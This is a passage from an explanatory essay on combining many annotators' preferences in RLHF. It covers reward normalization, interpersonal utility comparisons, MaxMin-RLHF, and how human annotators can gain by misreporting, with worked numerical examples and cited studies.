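Normalizing here means dividing each person's rewards by their standard deviation, which makes both preferences worth 2 points. With a conditioned policy, this helps Ben without hurting Ana. A shared policy can help Ben only by hurting Ana, so developers have to justify the new weights. Real conditioned policies fall between these two cases because all users share the model's parameters.

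Policy training can also exaggerate a compromise between annotators. Halpern and colleagues note that fine-tuning can narrow a policy's behavior even when the reward supports a broader range of responses, and that this narrowing amplifies any bias already in the reward.

Developers can avoid the compromise by training a separate policy for each user. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes this approach as direct but compute-intensive. It suggests instead keeping one shared policy and using each user's reward model to guide which words the policy generates.

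Even when users' rewards are on the same scale, policies trained separately for each user can serve some users worse than others. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, standardize each user's reward over the same set of behaviors so that one KL penalty constrains every policy to a similar degree. But they note that some rewards are much harder to optimize from the starting policy, which can leave users poorly served even when their reward models are accurate. Their method trains policies for users with easier rewards first, then uses those policies as starting points for the harder ones. In a test with 12 scripted users who wanted a simulated robot to run at different speeds, average satisfaction was 0.51, compared with 0.39 for the best alternative. Much of the improvement went to users whom standard training had served badly.

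In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026), conditioned policies for simulated driving were competitive with the alternatives, except for a user who wanted strictly cautious driving. In another simulated control task, the conditioned policies suited most users better than a policy trained on a single reward.

Scripted users have a known reward, so researchers can check how well a policy serves each of them. Among studies of real annotators, Raj's relabeling experiment comes closest to this check. It tested whether retrained policies favored the responses that PRISM participants had chosen, but it did not include those participants' ratings of what the new policies wrote.

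## Equal say and its rivals

A shared policy can serve one annotator better only by serving another worse, so developers need to set how much one person's points count relative to another's. For Ana, Ben and Chi, that rate determines which response wins. Ben's and Chi's scores have identical gaps between the three responses, so one rate covers both. If one of their points counts as much as k of Ana's, P wins when k is below 2.8, R wins when k is between 2.8 and 11.25, and Q wins when k is above 11.25. Averaging raw scores sets k to 1, so P wins, while z-scoring sets it to 8.5, so R wins.

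Economists and philosophers have long argued about whether such a rate exists and how to find it. They call this problem *interpersonal comparison of utility*. A person's utility for an option is a number that represents how much they prefer it.

### Why preferences fix no common unit

The standard way to measure one person's utility, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses choices between gambles. Suppose Ana is indifferent between getting R for certain and a coin flip between P and Q. Then R's utility for her is halfway between those of P and Q. If Ben is indifferent between R and a gamble with an 80% chance of Q and a 20% chance of P, R's utility for him is four-fifths of the way from P's to Q's.

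Such choices determine only the ratios between one person's differences in utility. Ben's utilities would predict the same choices if they were all multiplied by ten, or if 50 were added to each. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, choosing between coffee and tea, and Bob, choosing between beer and vodka. Their utilities alone give no meaning to the claim that the difference between the two options is twice as great for Alice as for Bob.

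The economist John Harsanyi proved that the only acceptable way to combine people's utilities is to add them, provided that each person and the group choose consistently between gambles, the group treats everyone symmetrically, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) restates this theorem for users of a language model. Even then, the sum depends on the units used for each person's utility, so developers still have to choose k.

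### Equal range

The simplest standard is the *zero-one rule*, which gives each person's worst option a 0 and their best a 1:

new score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Chi | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

This sets k to 9, and R wins narrowly. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) defend the rule axiomatically in *Relative Utilitarianism*. They start from Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the result. One of these conditions, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, is that the group's order of two options may depend only on how people compare those two. Dhillon and Mertens weaken Arrow's conditions, chiefly by letting the group's order also depend on how strong people's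 preferences are. The only rule that then satisfies all the conditions is to scale each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and add them.

Under this rule, which they call *relative utilitarianism*, moving one percentage point of probability from Ana's worst response to her best is worth exactly as much as doing the same for Ben. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* uses this trade-off to derive the rule from different axioms.

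The drawback is that an option nobody would choose can change the winner. Suppose the policy also writes a very bad fourth response, and all three annotators give it 0. Ana's range barely changes, but Ben's grows from 10 points to 70 and Chi's from 10 to 65, so their gaps between P, Q and R shrink to less than a sixth of what they were. The totals become 2.7 for P, 2.1 for Q and 2.5 for R, so the winner changes from R to P. Z-scoring makes the same switch, while the Borda count still picks Q. In a remark that Dhillon and Mertens quote, Arrow says this dependence on other options is unavoidable when comparisons of strength are based only on people's preferences, because the strength of a preference between two options has to come from comparing them with others.

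Developers can make the dependence less arbitrary by fixing the end points in advance. *Fair Utilitarianism* describes the zero-one scale as based on a "good" option and a "bad" one, which are generally, but not necessarily, the best and the worst. The harm scale in PluriHarms, for instance, has a fixed example at each end. Everyone's scale then has the same end points, but comparing scores between people still assumes that the difference between those two examples matters equally to everyone.

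### The argument for equal variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord developed their argument mainly for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to weigh the theories' verdicts against each other. They expect it to apply to comparisons between people too, with annotators in place of theories. They test any method by the *principle of equal say*, which holds that theories the person finds equally probable should have equal influence over the decision.

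They argue that range fails this test because it looks only at the two extremes. Their example is Sophie, who has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. On her form of utilitarianism, the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. If the two theories are given equal ranges, the lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. Sophie therefore shouldn't lie, even if her confidence in the second theory were only 0.000001%.

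A similar problem can arise with annotators. Suppose one annotator gives half of 100 responses a 0 and the other half a 100. Another gives a single 0, a single 100, and 49s and 51s to the rest. Both have a range of 100, but they hardly ever have gaps of the same size. The table shows how many of the first annotator's points one of the second's is worth when developers equalize different measures of spread:

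| Measure made equal | Worth of the second annotator's point |
|---|---|
| Range | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 7 |
| Average gap between two random scores | 17 |
| Average distance from the median | 25 |

The last three all give the second annotator more say on ordinary pairs. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that intuition doesn't settle which of the three is right, so they give two precise definitions of "equal say".

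**Distance from indifference.** Treat an annotator's scores for n responses as a point in n-dimensional space. An annotator who gives every response the same score lies on the diagonal and has no say. The further a point is from the diagonal, the more say that annotator has. The nearest point on the diagonal gives every response the annotator's mean, m, so the distance is

√(Σ (s − m)²)

which is the standard deviation times √n. Giving everyone the same distance therefore gives everyone the same variance. The argument assumes a finite number of options that all count equally, and it depends on using ordinary straight-line distance. Adding up the separate differences instead would equalize the average distance from the median, and using only the largest difference would equalize range. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, though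 they concede that this is partly a matter of mathematical taste.

**Voting power.** Suppose an annotator gets a tiny amount of extra weight before anyone knows what the others think. The extra weight changes the choice between A and B only if the others are almost evenly balanced. The chance that it does is proportional to the gap between the annotator's ratings of A and B, because a wider gap can overcome a larger opposing margin. Giving everyone the same chance of changing the outcome therefore means giving everyone the same average gap. But changing the outcome also matters more to an annotator with a wider gap, so the expected benefit is proportional to the gap squared. The average squared gap is twice the variance, so equalizing the expected benefit means equalizing the variance.

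The second argument needs more assumptions, namely that the others' opinions vary smoothly, that relabeling the options doesn't change any probabilities, and that whether one option is available doesn't depend on which others are. The variance version also measures the benefit in the same normalized units that decide the outcome. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively favor variance because it is the only measure that both arguments support.

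Equal say in this sense means that annotators have equal power before anyone knows the other scores. Once the scores are known, some annotators can still have more power than others. After z-scoring, for example, Ana was still the only annotator whose removal changed the winner.

A plain vote, such as a Borda count, can also give annotators equal say. With three responses, every annotator who has no ties gives out 2, 1 and 0 points, so everyone has the same range, variance and average gap. Unlike Borda, z-scoring keeps the ratios between one person's gaps. Ben prefers R to P by 8 points and Q to R by 2, and after z-scoring the first gap is still four times the second. The case for z-scoring over Borda therefore depends on those ratios being meaningful.

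### One prompt or the whole dataset

Normalization can equalize spreads within each choice or across all choices together. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call these *narrow* and *broad* methods, and they prove that every narrow method based on a statistic such as range or variance can produce cycles. Here is their example with ten annotators in place of weighted theories:

| | Four annotators | Three annotators | Three annotators |
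|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Response B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Response C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two responses are available, a narrow method gives every annotator the same gap, so the response that more annotators prefer wins. B beats A by 7 to 3, C beats B by 7 to 3, and A beats C by 6 to 4. A broad method normalizes over all three responses. Every annotator's scores here already have the same spread, so normalizing leaves them unchanged, and the totals are 9 for A, 10 for B and 11 for C. The broad method therefore ranks C above B and B above A, whichever two responses are available.

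Z-scoring each annotator's ratings within a prompt and normalizing each annotator's reward within a GRPO group are both narrow methods. Both risk cycles, and both treat every prompt as equally important to every annotator. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider the second objection stronger, since whether to tell a lie may be a minor question for a utilitarian and a grave one for a Kantian. They accept that broad methods are harder to apply, because people rarely know how an option compares with everything they might ever have to choose between. That is a bigger problem for developers, who need a procedure they can run, than for philosophers who want a standard of correctness.

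Z-scoring over a whole dataset is closer to a broad method, but it can go wrong when prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose two annotators each rate two responses to an easy question and two to a hard one. The first gives 90 and 86 on the easy question, then 20 and 16 on the hard one. The second gives 52 and 48 on both. Both annotators prefer the same response by 4 points each time, but the standard deviations of their ratings are 35 and 2, so z-scoring gives the second annotator's preferences 17.5 times as much weight. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' version averages the variance within each choice, which is 4 for both annotators, so it weights them equally. Developers could do the same if each annotator rates at least two responses per prompt.

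### Small preferences and high stakes

Equal say can lower total well-being even when nobody makes errors. Suppose one person would be 50 units better off with response A, because it explains how to reach a hospital by wheelchair, and two people would each be 1 unit better off with the shorter response B. With only these two responses, normalizing by range or variance makes all three preferences the same size, so B wins by 2 to 1 and total well-being is 48 units lower than it would be with A.

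Whether this is a fair objection depends on what equal say is for. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three possible aims. Normalization might measure how strongly different people prefer things. It might correct for some other problem, such as a person whose enormously strong preferences would otherwise dominate every decision. Or, if there is no fact about whose preference is stronger, it might just be a fair way to reach agreement. The wheelchair example counts against the first aim, since it assumes that one person has more at stake. Under the second, the example shows an accepted drawback, and under the third, its units have no meaning.

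They also discuss the reply that some theories have higher stakes and that a theory can't be treated unfairly. This reply is much weaker when applied to annotators, because they are people and can be treated unfairly.

The rival standard gives more weight to people with more at stake. It would get the wheelchair example right, but developers would need to know the stakes, and they can't learn those from scores or stated prices. They might do better with facts about who depends on an answer, such as who uses a wheelchair, but they would then be judging people's needs themselves instead of reading them from the data.

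The economist Amartya Sen objected in 1970 that the zero-one rule isn't uniquely fair, because other rules are just as symmetrical. One alternative is to give the worst option 0 and make each person's utilities sum to 1. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli later asked why we shouldn't equalize the distance from the mean to the best option. In the running example, these rules give different exchange rates:

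| What each annotator has in common | k | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (raw scores) | 1 | P |
| Distance from worst to mean (Sen's alternative) | 7.5 | R |
| Standard deviation | 8.5 | R |
| Range | 9 | R |
| Distance from mean to best (Sepielli's alternative) | 11.25 | Q and R tie |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that Sen's and Sepielli's alternatives treat mirror-image ratings differently. Suppose one annotator gives nine responses a 90 and the tenth a 0, while another gives nine a 10 and the tenth a 100. Their ratings are equally spread out, but Sepielli's rule gives the first annotator nine times the weight of the second, and Sen's does the reverse. This is a good reason to reject those two rules, but range, variance and the two other measures of spread all treat mirror images alike, so Sen's complaint still has some merit.

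Daniel Hausman drew a more radical conclusion in 1995, that well-being can't consist in getting what one prefers. Weintraub (1996), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, sets out his argument in three steps: the zero-one rule is the only way to compare different people's preferences; the rule is unfair; and a theory of well-being that allows no ethically acceptable comparisons is untenable. Weintraub rejects Hausman's arguments for the first step and says that the third, if correct, would also undermine other plausible theories of well-being. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also reject the first step, because variance provides another way to compare preferences. But if Hausman is right, annotators' preferences can't show which response does people the most good, however carefully developers scale them.

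### Protecting the worst-off group

Some developers would rather help whoever the policy serves worst than maximize an average. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit a separate reward to each group of annotators and then look for the policy that does best by this measure:

(lowest average reward of any group) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

At each step, their algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

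This rule needs more information than a sum does. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* distinguishes comparing *differences* in utility (does Ana gain more than Ben loses?) from comparing *levels* (is Ana worse off than Ben?). MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, likewise separate comparable units from comparable levels. To maximize a sum, developers need only comparable units, since adding a constant to one group's rewards raises the total for every policy equally. But the same constant can change which group is worst off:

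| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Group 2 after adding 5 | 5 | 6 |

With the original rewards, the worst-off group gets 0 from A and 1 from B, so B is better. If we add 5 to Group 2's rewards, the worst-off group gets 3 from A and 1 from B, so A is better. Adding this constant doesn't change any predicted choice, so no number of comparisons can show which zero is right. Changing the units can also change which group is worst off. If one group's reward is 3 and another's is 2, doubling the second group's makes the first the worst off.

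The problem also affects rules between the two extremes. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proposes a family of rules with one adjustable number, α. When α is zero, the rule is utilitarian, and as α becomes more negative, the rule gives more weight to whoever has the lowest reward.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested their method on a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating annotators from pairs of groups that wanted different things. The table gives the second group's win rate against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4:

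| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |
| One shared reward, groups of equal size | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| One shared reward, second group outnumbered 10 to 1 | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |

The annotators for MaxMin-RLHF were evenly split between the two groups, so the fairest comparison is with the middle row, where the gains are 8, 2 and 3 points. The test used only 50 prompts, so the smaller gains could easily be due to chance. Win rates compare two policies for the same group, so they can't show whether the algorithm correctly identified the worse-off group.

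Developers could set each group's zero at its average reward under the starting model. The rule would then help the group whose average reward had risen least during training. That is a clear aim, but it differs from helping the group the model serves worst.

### How annotators can gain by misreporting

All these rules assume honest scores, but under raw means, annotators can gain by exaggerating. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an evaluator who thinks a response deserves a 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it a 6. If the evaluator answers honestly, the average is 5, but a score of 0 lowers it to 4, which is closer to what the evaluator wants. With a median, the result is 6 either way, so the evaluator gains nothing by lying.

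Z-scoring prevents annotators from gaining influence by stretching all their scores, but they can still concentrate their spread on one response. When Ana, Ben and Chi are honest, z-scoring makes R win. Suppose Ben, who prefers Q, lowers R to the same score as P:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's honest z-scores | −1.39 | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| Ben's z-scores after scoring P and R the same | −0.71 | 1.41 | −0.71 |
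| New average of all three annotators | −0.29 | 0.37 | −0.08 |

Q now wins. The effect grows with the number of responses. If an annotator rates one response 4 and 99 others 3 on a five-point form, the favorite gets a z-score of √99, or about 9.9. Under raw means, the same ratings would give it a lead of only one point. By rating the other 99 equally, the annotator loses all influence over their order, but that matters little to someone who cares about only one topic.

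A Borda count removes both tricks but allows another. Ana honestly ranks the responses P, R, Q, and Q wins with 4 points to R's 3. If she gives just one false label, claiming to prefer R to P, R gets 4 points and ties with Q, her least favorite.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled reward follows the Borda count. Voting theorists already knew that this rule can give people a reason to misreport their preferences, so the researchers conclude that annotators can have one too. They did not measure how often annotators misreport.

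Annotators can game fitted sharpness by appearing consistent. In the earlier example, with noisy choices, the fit followed Ana's preferences and P won. If Ben and Chi instead choose Q over R and R over P every time, the fit follows their preferences and Q wins. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) notes that existing methods for adjusting annotators' weights, including ones fitted in this way, largely assume that people report truthfully. Rules that protect the worst-off group can also be gamed, as Kleine Buening and colleagues prove for MaxMin-RLHF.

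### Rules that resist misreporting

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests using rules that are harder to manipulate than Borda, such as those that pick the response preferred by a majority to every other, if one exists. Ana's false label would then not change the winner, since Q would still beat both P and R by 2 to 1. The paper also suggests modeling the differences between annotators and collecting richer feedback.

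However, no reasonable rule can completely prevent people from gaining by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this by treating reward learning as an election and applying the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Any rule that does prevent it must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. Either can be terrible for the group, which explains why full protection can reduce average welfare so much.

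Their median method also allows for uncertainty, by judging each policy on its worst plausible result. The most an annotator can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels per annotator, so it takes four times as many labels to halve it. But the bound on how far the policy falls short of the best one includes a term of about

k · √(d/n)

where k is now the number of annotators and d is the number of features in the reward. With 100 annotators and 10 features, each annotator would have to supply about 100,000 labels to bring this term down to 1, ignoring constants. The median annotator in the Community Alignment dataset supplied 67. The method also assumes that the policy can change each feature independently of the others, whereas a language model can rarely make an answer more detailed without making it longer.

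*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that when annotators never waver and can misreport only which response they prefer, not how strongly, RLHF approaches a rule that nobody can gain by manipulating. This rule is a form of *voting by issues*, which decides each question separately. Ana could still gain in the Borda example, probably because her three labels all affected one choice.

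When annotators waver, the result departs from this rule by an amount that depends on e^(−ηm), where η is their sharpness and m is their weakest preference on any question the model will face. If ηm is 5, this factor is below 0.01. So the method is safest when annotators are decisive. But decisive labels give the least information about how strongly annotators hold their preferences. Wavering gives more, but annotators can fake it.

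### Choosing the rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should deliberately use social choice theory, since training on many people's judgments already combines their preferences in an opaque or flawed way. They expect an explicit rule to be fairer and more widely accepted. They also expect input from more people to make models more accurate on factual questions, because a larger group is less likely to miss something important.

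The choice of voting rule can change which option wins. In one example, 23 voters rank three options. Borda count puts C first. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which builds a ranking from the largest majorities, puts B first.

Two proposals would make the rule for combining people's judgments explicit. In the first, several people rank the same responses, and developers merge the rankings with a stated voting rule before training the reward model. In the second, developers train a model to predict each person's ratings from their characteristics, simulate a representative population, and combine the predicted ratings with a stated formula. The second proposal corrects for an unrepresentative pool of annotators, but it needs ratings that are comparable between people, so developers would still have to decide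 how much a point on one person's scale is worth on another's.

An open rule also makes visible the choices about how to weight annotators, which normalization can hide. Voting rules normally satisfy *anonymity*, meaning the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. Giving more weight to annotators who do well on test questions violates this condition. Conitzer and colleagues think this may be acceptable when some evaluators have more experience, and leave open whether democratic norms should apply to AI training at all.

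Publishing the rule makes it easier to manipulate, since annotators may have less reason to misreport if they don't know the rule or one another's preferences. Conitzer and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on such ignorance, and compare relying on it to protecting a computer by keeping its design secret. They also worry that developers who are allowed to "correct" supposed errors in people's judgments could use the corrections to remove feedback they find inconvenient. Outsiders could detect this only if they had the uncorrected judgments and knew which annotator had made each one.
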